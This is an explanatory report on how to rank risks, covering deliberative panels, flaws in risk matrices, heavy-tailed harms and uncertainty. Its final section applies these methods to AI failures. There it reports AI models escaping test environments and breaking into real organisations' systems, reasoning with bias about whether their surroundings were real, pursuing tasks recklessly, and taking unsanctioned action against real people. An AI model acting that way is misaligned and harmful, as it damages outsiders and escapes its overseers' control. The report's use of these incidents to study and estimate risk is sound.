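Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method that combines expert evidence with a panel's values, in response to weaknesses in earlier rankings. Florig, Morgan and colleagues explain in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (2001) that most earlier projects had described risks in widely varying ways, and nobody had assessed whether their rankings were valid or whether another group would reproduce them.

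Experts first divide the risks into categories and choose attributes for comparing them, such as deaths per year or how much control people have. They then write a summary sheet for each risk in a standard format. In a later application to homeland security, each sheet had four pages. The first had a table of the attributes, and the others explained how the hazard does harm, who is exposed and what the authorities already do about it.

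Participants read the sheets and rank the risks as a whole, using their own judgement. This is the *holistic* ranking. They also say how important each attribute is to them, and the researchers calculate a *multi-attribute* ranking from the answers. A simple way to do this is with a weighted sum:

$$S_h = \sum_k w_k v_{hk}$$

where $v_{hk}$ is how bad hazard $h$ is on attribute $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is the weight that the participant gives to that attribute. The weights add up to 1. Here are invented scores for the town's two hazards, with the weights of two residents:

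| Attribute | Heaters | Warehouse | Ruth's weights | Omar's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Most deaths in one event | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lack of personal control | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With Ruth's weights, the heaters score 0.66 and the warehouse 0.42. With Omar's, the heaters score 0.40 and the warehouse 0.71. They accept the same facts but reach opposite rankings because their weights differ.

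If Ruth had put the warehouse first in her holistic ranking, that ranking would not have matched the one calculated from her weights. She could have overlooked how many people the heaters kill, or she could have cared more about catastrophe than her weights suggested. In *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck treat the two procedures as alternative ways of framing the same question, and hold that using both helps people reach their best-considered judgement.

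Participants can then revise their rankings before they discuss the risks and agree on a group ranking. They argue face to face, unlike experts in a Delphi study, who see one another's answers anonymously. Finally, each participant makes a private ranking, which may differ from the group's.

The choice of attributes can still affect the ranking. In the table, "most deaths in one event" gives extra weight to warehouse deaths that the expected toll already includes. That is appropriate if people think 40 deaths at once are worse than 40 separate deaths. But if the experts added three more attributes that describe disasters, the warehouse could easily move up the ranking without anyone deciding it should.

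Fischhoff also describes the process as constructing preferences, which implies that participants form at least some of their values during it. A different process might therefore produce somewhat different values.

### Trials of the method

The Carnegie Mellon team first tested the method on 22 health and safety risks at a fictional middle school. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports the results for 218 risk managers. The holistic and multi-attribute rankings had "reasonably high" consistency for both individuals and groups. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, though they did not always agree on which attributes were most important. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of risks the researchers call "high-variance".

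Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004) added environmental harm in *Ecological Risk Ranking*. In three sessions, 23 laypeople ranked 10 hazards in a fictional county in the American Midwest, with 20 attributes to consider. Again the two kinds of ranking were reasonably consistent. Participants generally thought health and safety mattered more than the environment, but rated some environmental attributes as more important than some health attributes.

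Agreement usually rose during the sessions. To measure it, researchers calculate the correlation between every pair of participants' rankings and take the average. The result is 1 if everyone ranks the hazards identically, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization*, a set of slides from an American research organisation, gives these figures:

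| Trial | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Environment, laypeople | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Environment, experts | 0.17–0.52 | 0.45–0.93 |
| Homeland security, Pittsburgh | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Homeland security, Los Angeles, first group | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Homeland security, Los Angeles, second group | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Willis and colleagues suggest that the materials and discussion helped people correct misconceptions and clarify their values. Group pressure would also increase agreement. In a regression predicting participants' final rankings in the homeland security trial, the group's ranking had a weight of 0.66 and the participant's own first ranking had a weight of 0.36. People therefore moved a long way towards their group but kept some of their original views. They rated the discussions as very open, at 5.2 out of 6, but people don't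 always notice pressure to conform.

Comparing separate groups is a better test, because members of one group can't put pressure on another. The three homeland security groups' rankings correlated at 0.78 to 0.88, which pressure within each group can't easily explain. But all three groups read the same summary sheets, so a mistake in the sheets could have misled them in the same way.

The method also seems to work outside the United States. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in which five groups of eight or nine people in China ranked 10 hazards based on one city's environmental programmes. Agreement rose, the two kinds of ranking were consistent, and cultural differences did not substantially affect how well the method worked.

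Officials in the United Arab Emirates used a risk ranking to shape a strategic plan. According to *Prioritizing Environmental Health Risks in the UAE*, 73 stakeholders in five groups strongly agreed that outdoor and indoor air pollution were the highest priorities. All five groups put soil and groundwater contamination among the lowest risks.

### Homeland security and a national survey

*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security used the method to rank threats that cross the border, including terrorism, drugs, illegal immigration and invasive species. A ranking gives the order of the threats but not how much more concern one raises than another. The department therefore added a step that scored them on a ratio scale, where a score of 20 means twice as much concern as a score of 10, so that it could identify the threats of much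 greater concern than the rest.

In 2016 the department asked RAND to assess a wider set of natural and human-made hazards, according to Domestic Preparedness. RAND's list included earthquakes, cyber-attacks, counterfeit goods and mass migration. One condition for inclusion was that a hazard relate to the department's strategic priorities. This makes sense for a department planning its own work, but it also illustrates the counter-reply about values, because the list already treated migration as a hazard even if a panel ranked it below earthquakes.

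A trial with members of the public allowed a comparison with an ordinary survey. In late 2012, 26 people attended one of three workshops, each lasting five or six hours, and ranked 10 hazards with the help of 17 attributes. In May 2013, RAND asked 528 people in a nationally representative internet panel to rank the same hazards after giving them a short summary and a table of data. These are the average ranks, where 1 means the greatest concern:

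| Hazard | Workshops | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic flu | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Hurricane | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| Earthquake | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Tornado | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| Terrorist nuclear detonation | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Terrorist bombing | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Toxic chemical accident | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Oil spill | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Anthrax attack | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Cyber-attack | 9.2 | 5.0 |

(The ranks from 1 to 10 add up to 55, but the workshop averages add up to 58.3, so some of them must be a little too high.)

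The workshop ranking was much closer than the survey ranking to the estimates of harm. Its correlation with a ranking by average deaths per year was 0.83, compared with 0.35 for the survey. For average economic damage, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.14. In the survey, people who had been through a hurricane ranked hurricanes 2.9 places higher than others did.

*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) concludes that the method works as intended, giving more informed rankings with less evidence of bias. That is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the method's effect. The researchers recruited volunteers for the workshops online or through school parent-teacher associations, rather than using a national sample. The participants also spent hours working through tables of deaths and damage, so it is not surprising that their rankings matched the tables better.

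The survey's timing may also have affected the ranking. It began three weeks after the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, and respondents ranked terrorist bombing first. Some respondents may have answered carelessly, since 13 apparently reported exposure to a terrorist nuclear detonation, which has never happened.

### Concern that survives information

After studying the evidence, the workshop participants still cared about more than the expected number of deaths. Half of them considered at least 15 of the 17 attributes. The three most important on average were the greatest number of deaths in a single event, average deaths per year and average severe injuries per year. People therefore seem to remain concerned about catastrophes even when they are well informed about the risks.

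Unfamiliarity, which is associated with high risk ratings in psychometric studies, mattered much less. The three least important attributes were the delay before health effects, the quality of scientific understanding and the uncertainty of the estimates. Personal control was in between, and 69% of participants said they considered it. But participants were responding to a list, which can prompt people to claim that they considered nearly everything on it. Control had almost no correlation with their actual rankings (−0.10).

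The trial was a fairly easy test of whether people with different values can agree on a ranking, because many of the harms were correlated. The workshop ranking had correlations above 0.8 with average deaths, injuries and economic damage. When one hazard is worse than another in most respects, people with very different values will rank them in the same order. This may also explain why the risk managers in the school study produced similar rankings despite disagreeing about the attributes. A harder test would use pairs like the heaters and the warehouse, where one hazard kills more people and the other is less fair or more catastrophic.

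A terrorist nuclear detonation came closest to such a test because it would be rare but kill an enormous number of people. One group ranked it first, another third and another sixth. But participants disagreed largely about a factual question, how likely such an attack was. Some pointed out that terrorists had never used a nuclear weapon, while others thought they eventually would because weapons keep advancing. Participants couldn't settle this from the summary sheets, because the estimates for this hazard had the widest range of the ten hazards.

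The average rank of 5.6 makes a nuclear detonation look like a moderate concern and hides both the panel's disagreement and the reason for it. In their *2000 Progress Report*, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argue that decision makers need a "thick description" along with the ranking, showing where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause problems. An official who knew that the panel disagreed about probability could ask for better intelligence about nuclear terrorism, which would not have resolved a disagreement about fairness or catastrophe.

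## Turning uncertain estimates into an order

A calculated ranking can hide as much as a panel's average rank. Analysts can put hazards in the wrong order even when they have a reasonable estimate of each one's probability and harm, and the table that many organisations use to sort hazards makes this mistake easy.

### How risk matrices misorder hazards

A risk matrix is a table with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high, and analysts rate a hazard by finding its cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics of these tables. The simplest has only four cells. Suppose that probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and that each splits at 0.5. A hazard below 0.5 on both is low, a hazard above 0.5 on both is high, and anything else is medium. Here are two invented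 hazards:

| | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes | 0.45 | 0.45 | Low | 0.2025 |
| Roof collapse | 0.10 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.06 |

Roof collapse gets the higher rating, although burst pipes have more than three times its expected harm.

The matrix can even get every such comparison wrong. Suppose that each hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. If both numbers are below 0.5, the matrix rates the hazard low, and their product is between 0.125 and 0.141. If either is above 0.5, the matrix rates the hazard medium, but the product is below 0.125. Every medium hazard therefore has a smaller expected harm than every low one, and choosing between them at random would give better results. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, where the more severe hazards are the less frequent ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in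 *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, expect this pattern to be common, because people work to make the most serious events rare.

Researchers used Canadian data on 12 infections that donated blood can carry to look for reversals, where a risk matrix rates a smaller risk above a larger one. They gave each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000 and multiplied it by the infection's frequency. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's problem were present. Yet the matrix ordered the real infections sensibly. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a product of 90, while the infections rated low had products from 0.003 to 3. Reversals appeared only after the researchers added invented infections that fitted the trend in the real data. This is mildly reassuring, but the severities were judgements, and none of the infections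 was rated high, so the test covered only part of the matrix.

The thousandfold range within the low rating is an example of range compression, in which very different risks get the same rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example five-level matrix for general-purpose AI whose top severity level starts at one death or $10 million of damage. An accident that kills one person would get the same severity rating as one that kills a million. The lowest likelihood level covers everything under 1%, so it does not distinguish a chance of 1 in 200 from a chance of 1 in a billion.

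Frequency categories can cause the same trouble at the top of the scale. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats Cox's earlier example of two fuel leaks. A small leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, while a large one releases 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating, and the large leak would rank as the greater risk because of its higher severity rating, even though the small leak releases more fuel in total, 52.5 pounds a week.

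### Multiplying ratings

Many organisations number their categories and multiply the numbers. These numbers are *ordinal*, which means they give only an order. Finishing second in a race, for example, does not mean taking twice as long as the winner.

Britain's National Risk Register, a government list of possible emergencies, has used five likelihood categories, each covering chances about five times as high as the one before. A hazard in category 4 is therefore about 25 times as likely as one in category 2, although its category number is only twice as large. Suppose that severity also rises fivefold with each category. Multiplying the category numbers gives a score of 5 to a hazard with a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 1, and a score of 6 to a hazard with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3. The second hazard scores higher but has only a fifth of the first's expected harm.

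Adding the ratings would give the right order here (6 and 5). When every category is the same multiple of the one before, each step up either scale multiplies expected harm by the same amount, so analysts should add the ratings. This example shows that adding and multiplying can give opposite orders, although Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, treats them as interchangeable for setting priorities.

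Engineers often multiply ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection to get a risk priority number. A fault rated 10 for severity and 2 for the other two scores 40, while a fault rated 4 on all three scores 64. In the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), medical physicists use such scores but concede that multiplying ordinal ratings "lacks formal validity" and can give too much weight to middling ones. Krisper also objects to counting detection at all, since being able to detect a hazard does not make it less severe. That objection is weaker, because people who detect a fault in time can often prevent the harm.

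### The case for matrices, and some repairs

Defenders of matrices mostly accept these criticisms but say that critics expect too much. Talbot, who helped to build commercial risk software, argues that a matrix is for starting a discussion and sorting hazards roughly, and that it matters little whether a hazard is third or fourth on the list. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* lists a quick view of the most significant issues among the advantages. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices, as long as the rating doesn't determine the decision.

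Talbot also expects independent teams to reach similar ratings if they define each risk and category precisely. According to Burgman, NASA similarly judged its early risk tables by whether the ratings were repeatable. Repeatability is a useful test of the definitions, but it doesn't detect reversals. Two teams could agree that burst pipes are a low risk and roof collapse is a medium risk, and both would have the order wrong.

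There is little evidence that risk matrices help people make decisions. A summary from SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, reports that researchers could find no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices were not always better than a paragraph of text. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind that work, reports that members of the public got only 7 of 18 comparisons right with one common design. It also reports that people favoured changes that moved a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. A manager with this bias could choose a small improvement that turns a red hazard amber over a much larger one that leaves it red.

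Some repairs are easy, such as changing a matrix's labels. Sutherland and colleagues found that people understood a matrix better when its labels rose at the same rate as the quantities, as in 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Krisper describes two of Cox's checks on the ratings. Every hazard with the lowest rating should have a lower risk than every hazard with the highest, and a small change should not move a hazard straight from lowest to highest. The four-cell matrix passes the first check but fails the second, because changing both inputs from 0.49 to 0.51 moves a hazard from low to high.

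*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) addresses another fault, which arises because the same event can turn out mildly or badly. In its example, forecasters issue a warning if any severity category has a probability of at least 10%. One storm has a 9% chance each of being moderate, severe and extreme, so it triggers no warning. Another has an 11% chance of being moderate and no chance of being worse, and it triggers one. The paper instead defines the categories as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme", and gives a probability for each. The chance of moderate or worse is then 27% for the more dangerous storm and 11% for the other. This also prevents anyone from lowering a hazard's rating by dividing its outcomes more finely.

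The most thorough way to fix a risk matrix is to remove its cells. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) reviews proposals to plot each hazard as a point on continuous, preferably logarithmic, scales of probability and severity. On logarithmic scales, hazards with equal expected harm lie along a straight diagonal line, so readers can see which hazard is worse and roughly by how much. But anyone who can place the points already has estimates of probability and severity, and could multiply them to rank the hazards without a plot.

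### Rare disasters

Multiplying real probabilities by real harms avoids the faults of ordinal scores, but the result can still be hard to use. Suppose polluted air kills 100 people in a region every year, and a dam above its main city has a 1% chance each year of bursting and killing 20,000. The dam's expected harm is 200 deaths a year, so it ranks first. But in 99 years out of 100, the dam kills nobody and polluted air does more harm.

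The order also depends on the yearly chance that the dam bursts, which is very hard to check. If that chance is below 0.5%, the dam's expected harm is below 100 deaths and polluted air ranks first. A long record without a burst is weak evidence that the chance is so low. The probability of going 50 years without a burst is 61% if the true chance is 1% a year and 82% if it is 0.4%, so such a record favours the lower figure by only about 4 to 3. Engineers can learn more by inspecting the dam or by studying what happened to many similar ones.

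An average is most useful when the harms are numerous and independent. A government that faces thousands of small hazards can expect each year's actual toll to be fairly close to the sum of the expected tolls. A city with one dam will never see anything like 200 deaths a year from it. That figure is still reasonable for comparing the dam with polluted air, but it is a poor forecast, so a ranking should also give the 1% annual chance of failure and the 20,000 deaths a failure would cause.

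### Heavy tails

The dam example assumes that a burst always kills 20,000 people. For many hazards the size of the disaster is uncertain too, and sometimes no size is typical. A quantity has a *heavy tail* if a few rare, very large values can account for much of the total. Adult heights, by contrast, have a *thin tail*, so the tallest person in a sample of a thousand hardly changes the average.

A simple model of a heavy tail is a power law. Suppose that every accident of some kind kills at least 10 people, and that the probability of more than $x$ deaths is

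$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{10}{x}\right)^a$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly larger accidents become rarer. If $a$ is 2, accidents that are ten times as deadly are a hundred times as rare. If $a$ is greater than 1, the average toll is $10a/(a-1)$, which is 20 deaths when $a$ is 2.

When $a$ is 1.1, the average is 110 deaths, but half of all accidents kill fewer than 19 people. Half of the expected deaths come from accidents that kill more than 10,000, and only about one accident in 2,000 is that large. A record of 100 accidents has a 95% chance of including none that large, and in that case its expected average is about 55, half the true figure. An analyst who used that average would probably rank the hazard too low and would see no sign of the error in the data.

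Estimating the exponent $a$ first doesn't help much, because the average is so sensitive to it. The average is 60 deaths when $a$ is 1.2, 110 when $a$ is 1.1 and 210 when $a$ is 1.05. A short record could easily be consistent with all three values.

At an exponent of 1 or below, the formula has no finite average. Real death tolls have one because they cannot exceed the number of people alive, but it depends on the largest disaster the analyst considers possible. With an exponent of exactly 1, the average is about 69 deaths if that limit is 10,000 and about 138 if it is 10 million. The average then reflects the analyst's assumptions more than the recorded accidents, so it is a weak basis for ranking the hazard against one with a steady toll.

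Analysts can instead show more of the distribution, using the kind of curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred to a single expected value. As Goerlandt and Reniers describe, they can draw several curves for one hazard, from optimistic to pessimistic, to show how unsure they are. If two hazards' curves cross because one causes more small accidents and the other more huge ones, their order depends on how much weight people give to catastrophes. Analysts should tell people this instead of settling the question with an average.

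### How likely is the order to be right?

Estimates are uncertain even for hazards without heavy tails, so their ranks are uncertain too. Monte Carlo simulation, which Krisper recommends in place of matrices, can measure this uncertainty. Analysts give each hazard a range of plausible values instead of a single number. A computer draws one value at random from each range, ranks the hazards, and repeats this thousands of times. If the ranges are right, the share of runs in which fires rank above falls is the probability that fires are the worse hazard.

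The table below applies this to four invented hazards. Each range has a 90% chance of containing the true number of deaths a year. The errors are multiplicative, so the true figure is as likely to be double the middle estimate as half of it. The last four columns give the probability of each rank, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| | Middle estimate | 90% range | Expected deaths | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
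|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated water | 30 | 3–300 | 80 | 33% | 13% | 53% | 1% |
| Fires | 50 | 25–100 | 55 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 0% |
| Falls | 40 | 20–80 | 44 | 23% | 46% | 30% | 0% |
| Lightning | 1 | 0.5–2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Contaminated water ranks first by expected deaths because the possibility that it kills several hundred people raises its average. But it has only a 33% chance of being the worst hazard and a 53% chance of being third. Fires have a 64% chance of killing more people than contaminated water. An analyst who used only the middle estimates would rank contaminated water third.

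If analysts start from a middle estimate and their errors are multiplicative, greater uncertainty is a reason to move a hazard up the ranking. In 1987, the EPA instead moved ozone depletion down its cancer ranking because the estimates were so uncertain.

The simulation has to reflect errors that hazards share. Suppose the estimates for fires and falls depend on the same uncertain count of elderly residents. The computer should draw that count once in each run and use it for both hazards. If it drew a separate count for each, it would exaggerate the chance that the two are in the wrong order.

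A simulation's reliability also depends on the ranges people put into it, and experts often make theirs too narrow. Goerlandt and Reniers distinguish uncertainty about what will happen, which a probability can express, from weakness in the evidence behind that probability. They review schemes in which analysts rate the evidence separately. In one scheme, uncertainty is low only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and the relevant processes are well understood. Few of the hazards in the 1987 rankings would have met all four conditions.

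### Tiers instead of ranks

The table of four hazards shows that lightning is a much smaller problem than the other three, but it doesn't support a firm order among those three. An accurate summary would put contaminated water, fires and falls in an upper tier and lightning in a lower one.

Tiers have their own weakness, because someone has to decide where each one ends. The EPA cancer group believed that its five categories reflected real differences in risk, but it called the exact position of the lines between them "somewhat arbitrary". A problem at the bottom of one category often had about the same risk as the problem at the top of the next. Dividing the list at large gaps in the estimates makes the lines less arbitrary, and analysts can put a hazard in two tiers if its range covers both. They should not create a gap where the estimates decline gradually.

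Using tiers is also a mistake when the estimates are good enough for ranks. If fires kill between 48 and 52 people a year and falls kill between 38 and 42, putting both in the same tier throws away useful information, much as a matrix does.

### Where one hazard ends and another begins

Tiers and simulations both start from a fixed list of hazards, but changing the list can change the order even when every estimate is exact. In the EPA's cancer ranking, common outdoor pollutants, which the agency calls "criteria air pollutants", came 22nd. They include fine particles. Some particles cause cancer, as do some of the organic vapours that the agency controls to reduce ozone, but the cancer group counted both under toxic air pollutants, which ranked sixth. Criteria pollutants would have moved into a higher category if the group had counted the particles and vapours there instead, even though people's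 exposure would have been the same.

Splitting a category can lower its rank just as easily. The EPA estimated that toxic air pollutants caused about 2,000 cancers a year, based on 20 substances or groups of substances. If it had listed each one separately, the average would have been 100 cases, the same as its estimate for applying pesticides, which ranked tenth. Some of the 20 would have ranked well below that.

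Risk-ranking projects have divided problems differently. In *Comparative Risk Projects*, Konisky (1999) contrasts Vermont, which ranked outdoor air pollution as a single problem, with Arizona, which divided it into three. Arizona rated fine particles high, hazardous air pollutants medium and most other air pollutants low. To compare such projects, Konisky merged related problems and gave the result either the highest or the average of the original ratings. Arizona's outdoor air pollution would be high under the first rule and medium under the second. Merging also hides which component is worst, so officials who saw only the combined rating would not know to start with fine particles.

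The EPA's list also mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of exposed people. Konisky notes that the agency's science advisers criticised this in 1990 because it left no consistent basis for comparison. But the list matched the way the agency organised its laws and programmes, which made the ranking easier to compare with the budget than one sorted by pollutant would have been.

*Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (Morgan, Florig and colleagues, 2000) argues that no way of dividing hazards is neutral, because defining the categories requires value choices that can have important effects on the ranking. It suggests that most organisations start with what enters the environment or with the events that set off the harm, then adjust the categories for other considerations. It also recommends trying several ways of categorising the risks and taking elements from each.

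Adding a hazard to the list can reverse the order of two others under some methods that score each hazard by its share of the total. Suppose that fires cause 60 deaths and $20 million of damage, floods on one river cause 20 deaths and $65 million, and deaths and damage have equal weight. Fires account for 75% of the deaths and 24% of the damage, an average of 49%, so floods come first with 51%. Adding a second river with identical floods lowers the average to 37% for fires and 32% for each river, so fires come first. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces such reversals to the rescaling of every score when the list changes. One remedy is to fix the weights in absolute terms, for example by deciding how many dollars of damage count as much as one death. A new entry then doesn't change the existing scores.

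Analysts can also limit the influence of categories by publishing the estimates behind the ranks. If a list gives the cancer cases for each substance, and not only ranks such as sixth and 22nd, a reader who disagrees with the EPA's treatment of air pollutants can move an estimate of 50 cases from one category to another and work out the new order.

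## Estimating AI failures that have no historical record

Many of the AI failures that worry researchers, such as an AI system causing a disaster that its operators cannot stop, have never happened, so analysts who rank them have no past cases on which to base an estimate. The lack of cases may mean that a failure is close to impossible, or that the systems have not yet been used enough, or in the ways that would cause it. The EPA's cancer group faced this ambiguity in 1987, when it put biotechnology in its bottom category because there were no known cases.

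Researchers have four main ways to make an estimate anyway:

| Method | What it starts from | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure bound | Tests in which the failure never occurred | An upper limit on the chance of failure per use |
| Precursors | Recorded events that contain some steps of the failure | A rate for the precursor, and a chance that the other steps follow |
| Extrapolation | Measured chances of a behaviour for many inputs | A forecast for a much larger number of inputs |
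| Scenario model | An estimate for each step towards the harm | Expected harm a year, with a range |

Ranking hazards by expected harm requires the amount of harm, which only a scenario model includes. Analysts can use results from the other three methods as inputs to that model.

### Tests without a failure

Suppose that testers run an AI system 1,000 times and the failure never occurs. If its chance per test is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The *rule of three* finds the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

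$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes all of n independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true rate could be higher, but a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

Ranking hazards by upper limits on their failure rates would tend to put the least tested ones first. Laplace's rule instead estimates the rate itself. After $f$ failures in $n$ tests, it puts the chance that the next test fails at $(f+1)/(n+2)$. With no failures in 1,000 tests, that is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. The rule assumes that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the tests. This is odd for a product that a company is preparing to sell, because it implies a 50% chance that the product fails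 more than half the time. Another common starting assumption would halve the estimate.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures over ten million uses, and Laplace's estimate of 0.1% would mean about 10,000. To bring the upper limit down to one failure in ten million uses, testers would need 30 million tests without a failure. Laplace's assumption also implies a 99.99% chance of at least one failure in ten million uses, although the true rate could be zero. That 99.99% comes mostly from the starting assumption, because 1,000 tests provide very little information about events as rare as one in ten million.

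The tests also have to be independent. If testers write 20 requests in 50 wordings each, they have 1,000 tests. But if the system always treats rewordings of the same request alike, the 1,000 tests provide only as much information as 20, and the upper limit is about 14%.

### When the model changes

Both rules assume that future uses will resemble the tests, and a new AI model can make that assumption false within months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security and no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it, but the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity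 simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If GPT-5.6 Sol had also made 12 attempts, the upper limit on its chance of success would have been about 22%, slightly below 3/n because 3/n is a little too high for so few tests. A model with a 22% chance would succeed 12 times in a row about once in 70 million tries. The limit could still have been correct for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would not have helped predict how its successors would perform.

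Expert judgement did no better here. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network. A bound may also not hold after a model is updated, even if the model keeps its name. AISI found that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved another network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

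The 12 out of 12 result is not a good estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra would break into a real company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and that a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But these limitations don't make the older model's record any more useful for predicting the newer models' performance.

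Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A zero-failure bound can also go out of date, so testers who publish one should state which version of the model they tested, what tools it had and which safeguards were on. Repeating the tests for every new version can be expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 1,000 runs would cost about $168,000 and 30 million about $5 billion.

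### Precursors

A record with no disasters often contains events that came part of the way towards one. Analysts can estimate the rate of disasters by multiplying how often such a precursor occurs by the chance that the remaining steps would follow. Suppose AI agents, which can take actions such as running programs, break into outsiders' computers by mistake four times a year. If one break-in in 50 would cause major damage, the expected rate is 0.08 major events a year, or one every 12.5 years on average. Records can show how often precursors occur, but estimating the chance that one would lead to disaster usually requires experiments or expert judgement.

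Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched for precursors in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts described a simulated hacking exercise with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Claude broke into the same company in four of the six runs, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

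In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explained that its first review had missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and no others as serious.

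The rate implied by these counts depends almost entirely on the denominator. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The first rate is nearly 3,000 times the second. An analyst would instead want the share of hacking exercises with an accidental internet connection in which the model attacked a real system. The wider search was good for finding incidents, but most of the additional transcripts gave Claude little or no opportunity to cause one.

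The chance that a precursor would become something worse is harder to estimate, although AI researchers, unlike people who study dams or power stations, can return a model to a point in a recorded event and run it again. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic replayed that moment many times, and the model stopped in only about 5.5% of the replays. The recorded outcome was therefore unusually good, and an analyst who treated it as typical would underestimate the danger.

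Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of one scenario, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates might not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

### What the precursors show

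How much the July incidents raise the estimate for future failures depends on their cause. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. On that view, closing the internet connection would remove most of the risk. By September, the company had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Models with those tendencies could do harm in other settings, even if nobody repeated the setup mistake.

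The later explanation has better evidence. The July account relied heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs, while the September assessment also used replays with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real barely changed Claude Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence became unambiguous. An incident at AISI also suggests that closing accidental connections would not be enough. AISI's *Incident Report* describes AI agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in a test where AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

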